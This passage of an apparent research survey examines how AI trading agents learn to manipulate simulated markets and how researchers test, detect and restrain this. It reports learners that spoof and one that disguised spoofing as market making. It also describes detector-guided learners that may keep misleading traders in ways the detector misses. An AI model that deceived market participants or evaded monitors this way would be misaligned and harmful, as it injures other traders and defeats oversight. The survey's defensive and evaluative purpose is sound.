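Most simulators draw their random numbers from one sequence. Suppose the next three numbers are 0.31, 0.84 and 0.12, and a trader buys if its number is above 0.5 and sells otherwise. Without the false bid, trader A takes 0.31 and sells, and trader B takes 0.84 and buys. With the false bid, A also takes 0.84 to decide the size of a larger order, so B gets 0.12 and sells, although B never looked at the bid.

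Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, show that this makes individual pairs of runs invalid as causal comparisons. Averages over many seeds still approach the right difference, since each run is a valid sample on its own, but the pairing no longer removes much noise. They propose calculating each random number from the seed and the name of the event, such as "trader B, fifth arrival, side", so that an extra draw by one trader doesn't change any other draw. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports meaningful reductions in variance from a similar approach in disease models.

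ABIDES limits the problem by giving each agent its own sequence of random numbers, but one extra draw still shifts all of that agent's later draws. A simple test is to make one trader draw a random number and throw it away. If anything else in the simulation changes, the pairs are unreliable.

### What a detector score can show

A high score from a detector such as Byrd's is a good reason to run a paired test, but it cannot replace one, because the detector has no information about why other traders changed their orders or who lost money.

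A low score is also inconclusive. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, recounts an experiment in which a model that generates orders learned to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as legitimate market making.

Accuracy on a balanced set of examples can also mislead. Suppose a detector catches 90% of spoofing sequences and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one sequence in 1,000 is spoofing, then 100,000 sequences contain 100 real cases. The detector finds 90 of them and also flags 999 honest sequences, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

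### Profits that exist only in the simulator

| Possible fault | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stale prices | Delay the learner's trades by a realistic amount | The profit disappears |
| Free cancellation | Let cancellations arrive late, and count accidental fills | False orders never trade in the original simulator |
| Forced closing trade | Vary the closing time and record profit step by step | The profit appears only at the close |
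| Victims who lose without limit | Give background traders a budget | The profit ends when the first victims run out of money |
| Built-in price drift | Repeat each run with buying and selling exchanged | The strategy makes money in only one direction |
| Accounting errors | Add up all traders' profits and the exchange's fees | The total is not zero |

Stale prices are difficult to judge because they also exist in real markets. Aldridge explains in a survey of market microstructure that when public news changes an asset's value, every quote becomes outdated at once, and the first trader to reach the exchange profits. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) cite evidence that these races occur about once a minute for each stock and account for about 20% of trading volume.

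A simulator is at fault if it lets the learner always act before the other traders. In Byrd's market, the learner's messages reached the exchange more than 600 times faster than those of the quickest trader it exploited. The researcher should delay the learner's trades and cancellations separately. If the learner still profits when its trades are late but not when its cancellations are late, it depends on withdrawing its orders in time, as do spoofers and many honest market makers.

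A spoofer's profit can come entirely from free cancellation. Suppose the bid in the invented example is for 2,700 shares and earns the learner 6 dollars per attempt. If someone fills the bid and the price then falls by 3 cents, the learner loses 81 dollars. Such fills in just over 7% of attempts would wipe out the gain. Wang and Wellman's scripted spoofer never risked this loss.

Simulators trained on data often drift, meaning that the price moves steadily one way even when the learner doesn't trade. Noble and colleagues average their estimates for buyers and sellers because any difference between the two would cause drift. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, let five neural generators run without adding any orders. For shares of the chipmaker AMD, the average drift per run ranged from a rise of 9 ticks to a fall of 251. A learner could profit from the larger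 falls just by selling early, and a researcher might mistake the falling price for the effect of those sales. Nigmatulin and colleagues remove the drift by taking half the difference between the price changes after purchases and after sales.

### Changing the set-up and training again

The checks so far examine one policy. A researcher can also retrain after changing something that should affect the conduct, or something that should not, and see whether the same conduct returns.

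A researcher can first replace the training reward with cash after liquidation, because the reward alone can produce a suspicious pattern, as it may have done for Tsaknaki and colleagues' learner. If the pattern disappears, the learner was probably responding to how the reward valued its holdings or to the reward's timing.

Experiments need to change the actions available to a learner one at a time, whereas Byrd's two learners differed in several at once. A learner that can post bids but can't cancel them for ten seconds would help to distinguish honest passive buying from spoofing.

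Repeating the training with different seeds guards against drawing conclusions from a striking result that arose by chance. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) studied a market in which the researchers assigned roles to the agents and supplied part of the structure for launching an asset, promoting it and selling out. Relations that recurred across repeated runs were better supported than rankings from individual results.

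Finally, the victims need a chance to switch strategies or learn new ones. The researcher can then measure the learner's profit again, retrain the learner against them and repeat the cycle. If the profit vanishes after the first round, the original result depended on the victims following one fixed rule, as Byrd's imbalance traders did. The opportunity may still matter if real traders take months to notice it, so a study should also report how many losses the victims suffered before they changed strategy.

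With so many settings to vary, some will look promising by chance. If manipulation is impossible and a researcher tests 20 independent settings at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will give a significant result. Preregistration, which means writing down the prediction and the analysis beforehand, reduces the temptation to report only the significant results. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) preregistered a simulation study with agents based on Anthropic's Claude models. Designing the market and the agents together helped, but through an interaction the researchers had not predicted, and the effect they had predicted did not appear.

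### When the reward defines the manipulator

Some researchers decide before training which agent will be the manipulator. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of trader on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. All three are rewarded for return minus trading costs, scaled by volatility, and penalized for holding the asset in a crash. The herd-follower also gets a bonus for holding an asset that has recently risen. The manipulator gets a bonus for every change in its position and gives little weight to later rewards. This bonus is meant to imitate front-running, which is trading ahead of someone else's order, and wash trading, which is trading with oneself to simulate activity.

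These agents each train alone on recorded prices that their trades cannot change, as Aldridge and colleagues acknowledge. The manipulator therefore has no other trader to front-run or deceive. If it trades often, that shows only that it responded to a bonus for trading often.

Aldridge and colleagues report that manipulators had the fewest periods of stress, but that these lasted the longest. They define stress as hours in which the agent's own strategy lost more than 2%, so the result describes the agent's losses, not damage to the market. The long periods were most visible around crashes near the end of the test period, and the researchers judged their length by eye. They state in one place that the results average five random seeds and in another that each configuration was trained only once. If there was only one run, the difference between manipulators and the other types of agent could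 easily be chance.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, lets trades move the price. It models a pool of two assets that sets prices by a formula. A trader's own price impact cancels out of the expected profit from a round trip, so the trader can profit only from the herd-followers, who buy after a rise and sell after a fall.

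Without a bonus for manipulation, profit-seeking traders in this model learn either to trade ahead of the herd or to stay out. Which they learn can depend on where training starts. In one example, when 15% of the traders began by trading ahead of the herd, almost all of them stopped. When 40% began that way, 98% ended up trading ahead of the herd, and the average run of falling prices lengthened from 2.6 to 3.6 periods. A researcher who tried only one of these starting points would have missed the other result.

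Aldridge interprets this as the front-running that the manipulator's bonus was meant to imitate. But each trader in the model is too small to affect the price and profits by predicting what the herd will do. This strategy is closer to forecasting than to trade-based manipulation, even though the traders together make price swings last longer.

The follow-up also revises the earlier findings. Traders who maximise risk-adjusted return looked stable when they traded alone, but they can amplify a herd when they trade in the same market. The herd-followers' short periods of stress may come partly from the actions available to them, because a herd-follower that sells half its maximum position after every losing hour holds nothing after two such hours. The proof of this assumes that the herd-follower looks only at the last hour, but the trained agents looked at the last four and 24 hours.

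### Why ordinary data cannot validate an unusual order

Researchers usually test a simulator's realism against stylised facts, which are regularities that appear in many real markets. *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation* (2023) checks more than ten, including that buy orders tend to follow buy orders, that an imbalance of incoming orders moves the price, and that volatility rises with trading volume.

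A simulator that fails these tests is suspect, but one that passes may still misrepresent how traders respond. *Get Real* (2019) cites a simulation in which traders who placed orders at random reproduced realistic prices, spreads and price impact, even though such traders cannot be misled. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* measured stylised facts in replayed data with and without the learner and found no significant change. The paper acknowledges that this comparison tested the recorded data, not the market's response to the agent.

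Aldridge's follow-up gives a mathematical example of what a distribution can miss. The return in each period is

$$r_t = \beta\,\mathrm{sign}(r_{t-1}) + \eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is random news. If $\beta$ is positive, traders follow the last price move, and if it is negative, they trade against it. Reversing the sign of $\beta$ leaves the distribution of single-period returns exactly the same. Yet when $\beta$ is as large as the standard deviation of the news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second. A learner that pumps the price would attract buyers in one market and sellers in the other.

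*LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding test for generative simulators. It compares real and generated order data on statistics such as the spread, order imbalance, volume and time until cancellation. One of its distance measures adds up the absolute differences in probability between the two distributions and halves the total. If the spread is one tick 70% of the time in real data and 60% in generated data, and two ticks otherwise, the distance is 0.1. The benchmark also compares statistics under particular conditions, such as the spread at each hour of the day, and tracks how errors grow as the simulation runs.

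Errors grew in every model that Nagy and colleagues tested. For Alphabet shares, a neural network could still tell the best model's output from real data, scoring 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

LOB-Bench tests price response by averaging the price change after each type of order at the best prices, in both real and generated data. However, the model places the orders in the generated data itself, in the normal course of trading, so the average mixes the effect of an order with the effect of any news behind it.

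Large false bids cause a further problem because the data may contain almost nothing like them. Suppose a queue of 1,000 shares attracts one extra purchase a second, and no queue in the data is longer than that. A simulator in which the response keeps growing in proportion to the queue fits the data as well as one in which it stops growing at 1,000 shares. If a learner raises the queue to 3,000 shares, the first simulator produces three extra purchases a second and the other still produces one. Training favours profitable behaviour, so it draws the learner towards untested situations where the simulator overstates profits. Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, attacked a generative simulator to find such weaknesses and used what they found to improve it.

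### Injecting orders to test the response

Nigmatulin and colleagues directly test how neural networks that generate order flow respond to inserted orders, using five networks on five stocks. They insert 100 purchases or sales at intervals and compare runs where these orders are visible to the network with runs where they are hidden, using the same seeds. Hidden orders still trade in the simulated exchange, but the network receives no information about them.

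The networks responded to the visible orders, which moved the price at least three times as far as the hidden ones in all 25 combinations. But the response was unrealistic. On AMD, the price impact was 4 to 17 times as large as studies of real markets suggest. After a large order ends, real impact typically falls to between half and two thirds of its peak, but in four of the five networks the AMD price kept moving in the same direction.

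A replay of recorded orders matched real order flow almost by definition, yet it showed no impact at all. A better LOB-Bench score did not reliably go with a more realistic response either. Models that ranked higher tended to be closer to the real impact curve for Alphabet but further from it for Microsoft.

The lack of decay in price impact is the most worrying result for a study of manipulation. A learner's purchases would hold the price up much longer than in a real market, which could make a pump and dump look easier than it is. The learner might still make no money, since its sales would also lower the price too much. Injecting purchases followed by sales would show which effect is stronger.

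This benchmark tests only orders that trade immediately, so it cannot validate the simulated market's response to a bid that the learner cancels. *DiffLOB* (Wang and Ventre, 2026) proposes a separate test of whether generated markets change consistently when a researcher changes the future trend, volatility, liquidity or order imbalance. This test is useful, but a generated market can pass it even if its response is the wrong size.

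It is hard to measure how real markets respond to false bids because U.S. law forbids placing them, even as an experiment. Order records from spoofing cases may be the closest substitute, but they cover only manipulators who were caught.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose false bids add 4 dollars to a trade whose profit has a standard deviation of 200 dollars. To detect the difference 80% of the time with a 5% significance test, the number of runs of each version is roughly

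$$n = 15.7\,(1-\rho)\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the expected gain, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of profit and $\rho$ is the correlation between paired results. The constant is twice $(1.96+0.84)^2$, from the significance level and the desired 80% chance of detection.

| Correlation between paired runs | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated runs) | 39,250 |
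| 0.9 | 3,925 |
| 0.99 | 393 |

Misaligned random numbers lower the correlation, which can raise the number of runs a test needs from hundreds to thousands. A test with just enough runs to put the expected average two standard errors above zero would miss a real effect of that size about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many runs.

The formula works poorly when losses are rare and very large. If a false bid trades by accident once in 1,000 runs and loses 5,000 dollars, the average loss is 5 dollars a run, more than the 4-dollar gain. About two thirds of tests with 393 pairs would include no such accident and would wrongly show that spoofing is profitable.

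Running one trained policy many times also doesn't show whether another training run would produce a similar policy. Suppose trained policies earn 4 dollars on average, but their true profits vary between policies with a standard deviation of 6 dollars. Even with unlimited tests of each policy, a researcher would need about 18 training runs to show that the average is above zero. Showing that manipulation is rare also takes many runs. If none of ten trained learners manipulates, the true rate of manipulation could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

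Nigmatulin and colleagues found the same problem with trading days. With fewer than five days of data, running many simulations often produced a narrow confidence interval, but that interval contained the full-sample result only 40–68% of the time.

They also tested their method on cases with known answers. In 500 trials with no real effect, it never reported one, and it recovered planted effects with only a small bias. A manipulation study can run the same kind of test by putting a scripted spoofer in a market where spoofing is profitable, then in one where no trader reads the order book. If the measurement misses the profit from deception in the first market or reports one in the second, its results for a learning agent are weak evidence.

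### Do simulations exaggerate the problem or understate it?

Simulations probably exaggerate the profits from manipulation. Many background traders cannot adapt, cancellation is often free and instant, and the learner rarely pays realistic fees. Noble and colleagues warn that a simulator that ignores the user's own effect on the market "overstates profits and understates risk". The generative simulators that Nigmatulin and colleagues tested instead react too strongly to purchases. Researchers also tend to build markets where they already know manipulation is possible.

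Simulations may also miss forms of manipulation that a better-equipped learner would find. Most of the learners described so far trade one asset, have a handful of actions and start with random behaviour. A trading firm could give its program more data, longer training and access to several markets. An agent based on a language model may already have been trained on text about manipulation, so it would not need to discover the idea by trial and error.

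The evidence that simulators exaggerate manipulation is stronger than the evidence that they understate it. Researchers have measured how profits shrink when traders can adapt and how far simulated price impact differs from real price impact. The argument for understatement relies mostly on what the simulations leave out, and nobody knows how much those things would add. Still, these omissions make a failure to find manipulation in a simple market weak evidence about a more capable program in a richer one.

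One way to test whether a result might carry over is to run the trained policy, without retraining, in a simulator built on different principles. If a policy trained in an ABIDES market still profits from misleading traders in a generative market, the result is less likely to come from a fault in the simulator, though both simulators could share one. If the profit disappears, the researcher should retrain in the second market before rejecting the result, because the policy may only have adapted too closely to the first. Even success in both would not establish what happens on a real exchange. *The Market Is the Reward* likewise describes its own simulation as an illustration, not a test of any deployed market.

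## Restraining the learner and changing the market's rules

A developer who finds that a learner manipulates a simulated market can change the learner's permitted actions or its rewards. An exchange cannot retrain its customers' programs, but it can change its rules to make manipulation less profitable. Most of these measures also disadvantage honest traders.

### Taking actions away

Byrd's restricted learner could only buy, sell or wait, so it could not place a false bid. It lost money on only 5% of days, and its average loss on those days was 195 dollars. This restraint is dependable because it works even if nobody can recognise spoofing.

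Restricting a learner's actions also rules out honest conduct that needs the same actions, such as a market maker posting and cancelling quotes. The restriction does not prevent manipulation through real trades, since a learner that can buy and sell can still pump a price or move a benchmark.

A cap on order size is a milder restriction. When the unconstrained learner bid for 750 shares instead of 1,500, each of the nine slower imbalance traders lost 118,565 dollars a day, down from 546,697. But each lost only 1,776 dollars a day when the learner could not post bids at all, so a cap of 750 shares would still leave them losing 67 times as much.

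### A detector that guides training

Researchers often make reinforcement learning safer by penalising bad outcomes or forbidding dangerous actions. Byrd argues that these methods suit harm that a program can measure immediately, such as a large loss, better than they suit spoofing, where each order is acceptable on its own and only the sequence is a problem. He therefore let two learners use all six actions and used the detector to guide each one in a different way.

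One method reduces the reward. When the learner closes a profitable position, its reward $r$ becomes

$$r' = r\,(1-\Theta)$$

where $\Theta$ is the detector's score, from 0 to 1, for the learner's last 20 actions at the exchange. A profit of 100 dollars with a score of 0.9 counts as 10 dollars. Losses still count in full.

The other method leaves the reward alone and filters the learner's choices. The program adds each possible action $a$ to the recent history, obtains a score $\Theta_a$ for the result, and chooses the action with probability

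$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)(1-\Theta_a)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,j)(1-\Theta_j)}}$$

The table shows the effect on three actions with invented estimates and scores.

| Action | Estimated value | Detector score | Probability without filter | Probability with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh bids | 4 | 0.9 | 87% | 15% |
| Sell | 2 | 0 | 12% | 75% |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 2% | 10% |

The filter discourages a suspicious action but doesn't forbid it. Even with a score of 1, the action is as likely as an unflagged one with an estimated value of zero. If the action's estimated value is negative, the flag makes the learner more likely to choose it. For example, with an estimate of −2, a score of 0.9 raises the action's weight in the formula from 0.14 to 0.82. Blocking every action above a chosen score would avoid this, but would also block some honest actions.

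Reducing the reward has a similar limit, because it can cut a flagged profit to zero but can't turn it into a loss. The unconstrained learner earned up to 120,997 dollars a day. Even a 99% reduction would leave 1,210 dollars, more than twice what the honest policy earned, so the method works only if scores are very close to 1.

The learner also has difficulty identifying which actions reduced its reward, because the state it observes does not include its last 20 actions. The same sale in the same observed state may therefore earn the full reward at one time and a tenth of it at another.

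If the detector fails after training, a learner trained on reduced rewards still has low value estimates for the spoofing that the detector recognised. A filtered learner, however, receives the full reward for any spoofing that gets through, so its estimates for that spoofing may stay high, and it could start to spoof if someone switched the filter off.

### Did the guided learners stop misleading other traders?

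The table compares the guided learners with Byrd's other traders. Profits are averages in dollars per trader per day. The unconstrained learner's profits are for bids of 2,500 shares, while its score is an average over all bid sizes.

| Experimental trader | Detector score | Its own profit | Nine slower imbalance traders | Fastest imbalance trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner that can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 |
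| Hand-written spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 | −14,827 |
| Unconstrained learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 |
| Learner with filtered actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 | −12,070 |
| Learner with reduced reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 | −10,882 |

Byrd concludes that the guided learners earn high profits without learning to spoof. They certainly do less harm than the unconstrained learner, and they avoid its rare but very large losses. If accidental fills caused those losses, the guided learners may have left fewer false bids where they could be filled.

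But the question isn't settled, because the imbalance traders still lose far too much. Each of the slower ones loses almost 50 times as much as when the learner can only buy, sell or wait, and the fastest one goes from a profit to a loss. Every group of traders, including the bystanders, gains or loses in the same direction as under the hand-written spoofing policy, by 41–81% as much. A learner that followed that policy half the time would score about 0.4, but the guided learners did roughly half the policy's damage with a tenth to a sixth of that score.

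The restricted learner could not bid passively, so some of the guided learners' extra profit may come from honest bids that traded at good prices. The imbalance traders also follow a fixed rule and might lose heavily to anyone who posts large quotes, honest or not. But none of the honest traders Byrd tested cost them anything close to 84,000 dollars a day.

The other explanation is that the learners kept misleading the imbalance traders with sequences the detector had not learned to recognise. The detector learned from one hand-written strategy, so it could miss others. A low score cannot rule this out, because lowering it was part of the training. Byrd acknowledges that he equates spoofing with a high score and that guidance can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises.

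Paired runs, with the guided learners' cancelled bids visible in one and hidden in the other, as in the previous section, would distinguish between the explanations. Byrd does not report this test, so his experiment supports the claim that guidance reduces harm, but not that it ends spoofing.

He recommends that firms use several detectors together. This would help most if the detectors made different mistakes and the developer kept at least one out of training to check the result. Manipulators can adapt to detectors, so a good result may not last.

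The profit lost to guidance also depends on the baseline. Byrd reports that the guided learners earn 30–40% of the spoofing agents' profit. They earn 17–18% of what the unconstrained learner earns at its most profitable bid size.

### Constraining the profit from deception

A developer could instead constrain the deception itself. In its simplest form, the learner maximises expected profit $E[R]$ subject to a limit $d$ on a measured quantity $D$:

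$$\max E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[D] \le d$$

For spoofing, $D$ could be the difference in profit between the visible and hidden runs described in the previous section. One standard way to limit the average of $D$ is to train the learner on $R-\lambda D$, raising $\lambda$ while the average is above the limit and lowering it while it is below.

In the invented example from that section, $D$ averages 6 dollars. The deception still adds 3 dollars to the reward when $\lambda=0.5$, adds nothing when $\lambda=1$, and subtracts 6 dollars when $\lambda=2$.

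The same values of $\lambda$ would work even if deception earned 100,000 dollars. A fixed penalty has to be set to suit the market. On Martínez-Miranda and colleagues' small grid, for example, a penalty of 4.53 units made honest trading optimal. A constraint of this kind also depends on the effect of conduct, so the developer does not have to decide whether a program can have intent.

$D$ is hard to measure because each training episode needs a second run and the difference between the two runs is noisy. A developer can calculate $D$ only in a simulator, so the constraint would be wrong if the simulator responded unrealistically to cancelled orders. The limit also covers only what $D$ measures, so a pump and dump needs its own measure.

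None of the learners described so far trained under such a constraint, so there is no evidence yet about how much profit from honest trading it would remove.

### Hiding the best prices

An exchange can make false orders less effective by showing less of the order book. Wang and colleagues propose a rule they call cloaking, which hides a set number of price levels on each side, starting with the best. Orders at the hidden prices can still trade.

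In the order book from the first section, hiding one level on each side would conceal the 300 shares wanted at 10.00 and the 300 offered at 10.02. Traders would see a best bid of 9.99 and a best offer of 10.03. A spoofer would have to place a false bid at 9.99 or lower for traders to see it, and at 9.99 it could not tell whether any real bids stood ahead of its own to absorb incoming sales. The spoofer would then need to bid lower, where a false order is less persuasive, or accept more risk of buying the shares.

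Wang and colleagues find that cloaking can reduce manipulation and benefit traders overall, but only under some market conditions, because honest traders also lose information.

Their tests of self-protection give a rough idea of the trade-off. Moving the false bid from behind the best bid to behind the second-best bid cut the spoofer's extra profit by almost three quarters. But ignoring the best prices cost HBL traders 8 to 10 ticks each, while spoofing cost the average background trader in the same three markets about 2 to 6 ticks. If cloaking costs as much as ignoring the best prices, it would do more harm than the spoofing it prevents.

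Cloaking could still be worthwhile where spoofing would drive traders away from the order book altogether. In the market with 65 traders, high shocks and medium noise, that response cost each trader about 32 to 35 ticks, so cloaking would be worthwhile there if it kept the visible part of the book useful enough to read. These estimates come from separate experiments and don't account for how traders would change their strategies once the exchange hid the prices.

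A spoofer might try to discover the hidden prices by sending probing orders. Wang and colleagues designed strategies that do this and found that the effort and risk exceeded the gains. This is encouraging, but the researchers wrote those strategies in advance, and a learner that could search for its own would be a harder test.

Cloaking has one advantage over self-protection, which helps little unless many traders adopt it. An exchange can hide the prices from everyone at once.

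### Charging for cancelled orders

A cancellation fee makes false orders more expensive without hiding any order-book information. Byrd's learner paid a small cost for every request it sent to the exchange, including cancellations, and still learned to spoof. To deter spoofing, a fee therefore has to be significant relative to the profit from it.

Cartea and colleagues' estimates for Cisco allow a rough calculation of the cancellation fee that would remove the gain from placing a large bid before an offer to sell. The expected number of trades was 0.36 with a large bid and 0.25 with a small one. If each trade is for 100 shares and the spread is one cent, the extra 0.11 trades earn 5.5 cents. A bid needs about 2,000 shares to shift the balance of the order book, so a fee of 0.00275 cents per cancelled share would remove the gain.

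An honest market maker would pay the fee too. The table assumes that it earns half the spread, or 50 cents, on each order of 100 shares that trades.

| Orders cancelled for each one that trades | Fee of 0.00275 cents per share | Fee of 5.5 cents per order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.5 cents | 1.10 dollars |
| 999 | 2.75 dollars | 54.95 dollars |

The lower cancellation rate is close to the ratio of cancellations to market orders that Bonart and Gould counted at the best prices of Nasdaq stocks. The higher rate matches the data in which traders cancelled 99.9% of limit orders. A fee per share would burden honest traders much less, because false orders are unusually large. But it would still cost the market maker 11% of its revenue at the lower rate and more than five times its revenue at the higher rate.

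Market makers would probably respond to a cancellation fee by cancelling less often and quoting wider spreads. Wider spreads could restore part of the incentive to spoof, because they raise the profit on each limit order that trades. None of the simulations described so far introduces a cancellation fee and then lets all the traders choose new strategies, so it is unclear whether any fee would deter spoofing without also deterring honest quoting.

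### Making orders stay in the book

A minimum resting time prevents a trader from cancelling an order until it has been in the book for a set period. This makes false orders risky, because someone may trade against them before the trader can cancel them.

The minimum period has to be longer than a spoofer would wait anyway. In Byrd's market, a false bid must stay in place until the imbalance traders have reacted. Their messages alone take at least 21 microseconds, so a minimum of a few microseconds would have no effect.

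In the example from the previous section, accidental fills wiped out the spoofer's gain when they occurred in about 7.4% of attempts. If spoof bids fill on average once in every 100 seconds of exposure, the chance of a fill reaches 7.4% after 7.7 seconds.

An honest market maker would have to leave its quote in place for 7.7 seconds, which is a long time. If price-moving news arrives on average once a minute, there is a 12% chance that some arrives before the market maker can withdraw the quote. It would quote wider spreads to cover the expected losses, so customers would pay more to trade.

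The closest evidence on a resting rule comes from Gu and colleagues. Their spoofer earned less when it arrived less often, partly because its false bids stayed exposed for longer, but also because it had fewer chances to sell. The background traders kept the same strategies, so the experiment cannot show how a whole market would adapt to such a rule.

### Trading in batches

Most exchanges match orders continuously, but in a batch auction the exchange collects orders for a short period and then executes all possible trades at one price. This removes most of the advantage of speed, because orders that arrive a microsecond apart belong to the same batch.

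An auction's effect on spoofing depends on whether the exchange publishes the orders or an expected price while it collects orders. If it publishes neither, a bid withdrawn before the auction misleads nobody, and a bid that remains may trade. If it publishes either, a false bid can still influence other traders until its owner cancels it.

Batch auctions do less to prevent other misconduct. Dou and colleagues' market and the ABIDES-MARL experiments work much like sealed batch auctions, because traders submit orders together and receive a common price. The speculators in Dou and colleagues' market still kept their profits above the competitive level. Both studies include learners that adapt to one another, but neither compares batch auctions with continuous trading in an otherwise identical market.

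Batch auctions may make dealers less willing to undercut one another if the auction splits orders equally among tied quotes instead of filling the earliest quote first, as in Han's model. A test of batch auctions should therefore measure customers' costs as well as spoofing.

The table lists each measure's expected effects, based on how it works. Simulations have barely tested these effects, except for those on false orders in the first three rows.

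| Measure | False orders | Pumping with real trades | Quotes from several dealers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit orders for the learner | Impossible | Still possible | Learner cannot act as a dealer |
| Guidance from a spoofing detector | Fewer of the kinds it recognises | Little effect | Little effect |
| Hiding the best prices | Less persuasive | Still possible | Undercutting is harder to see |
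| Cancellation fee | More expensive | No direct effect | Probably wider |
| Minimum resting time | Riskier | No direct effect | Probably wider |
| Sealed batch auction | Cannot mislead before the auction | Still possible | Depends on how ties are shared |

None of these measures removes the incentive to manipulate for a trader whose contract pays according to a benchmark. That trader makes real purchases, and hiding queues or charging for cancellations does not affect the contract's payment.

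### What supervisors ask of firms

Supervisors cannot choose a firm's reward function, but they can ask how the firm tested its program. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, considered how firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. According to Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*, he wanted firms to train and test trading systems extensively in multi-agent sandboxes, which are simulated markets with other active programs.

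That is close to the testing this subject needs, but it was only advice, and Kitco (2024) reports that Hall was giving his personal views. He also said that programs should comply with the spirit and the letter of regulation, and that the trading manager would be responsible for an algorithm's harmful conduct.

Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time and would tend to raise any concerns with the firms first, as Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

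The Bank also runs its own simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes a letter in which Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden rejected the Treasury Committee's claim that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The tests focus on herding, in which many programs trade the same way at once. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes Breeden as saying the Bank is studying which features of an agent's design could cause herding and that the work can also explore ways to reduce it.

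This work could give researchers better background traders, but a herding test does not measure manipulation. Programs can herd without misleading anyone, and a single spoofer can profit when the other traders behave quite differently from one another.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, uses firmer language about testing. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises the FCA's October 2026 observations on good and poor practice. Firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure, and senior managers are personally responsible for them. The FCA also said its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses.

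In November 2026, US Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. He called for guarding against collusion and manipulation but did not set a testing standard.

These statements treat testing in general as an obligation, but the proposal to test trading programs against one another is only a recommendation. The difference matters because a stress test can cover system failures and extreme prices without including any traders the learner could mislead. A program that would spoof when it met traders who read the order book could pass such a test.
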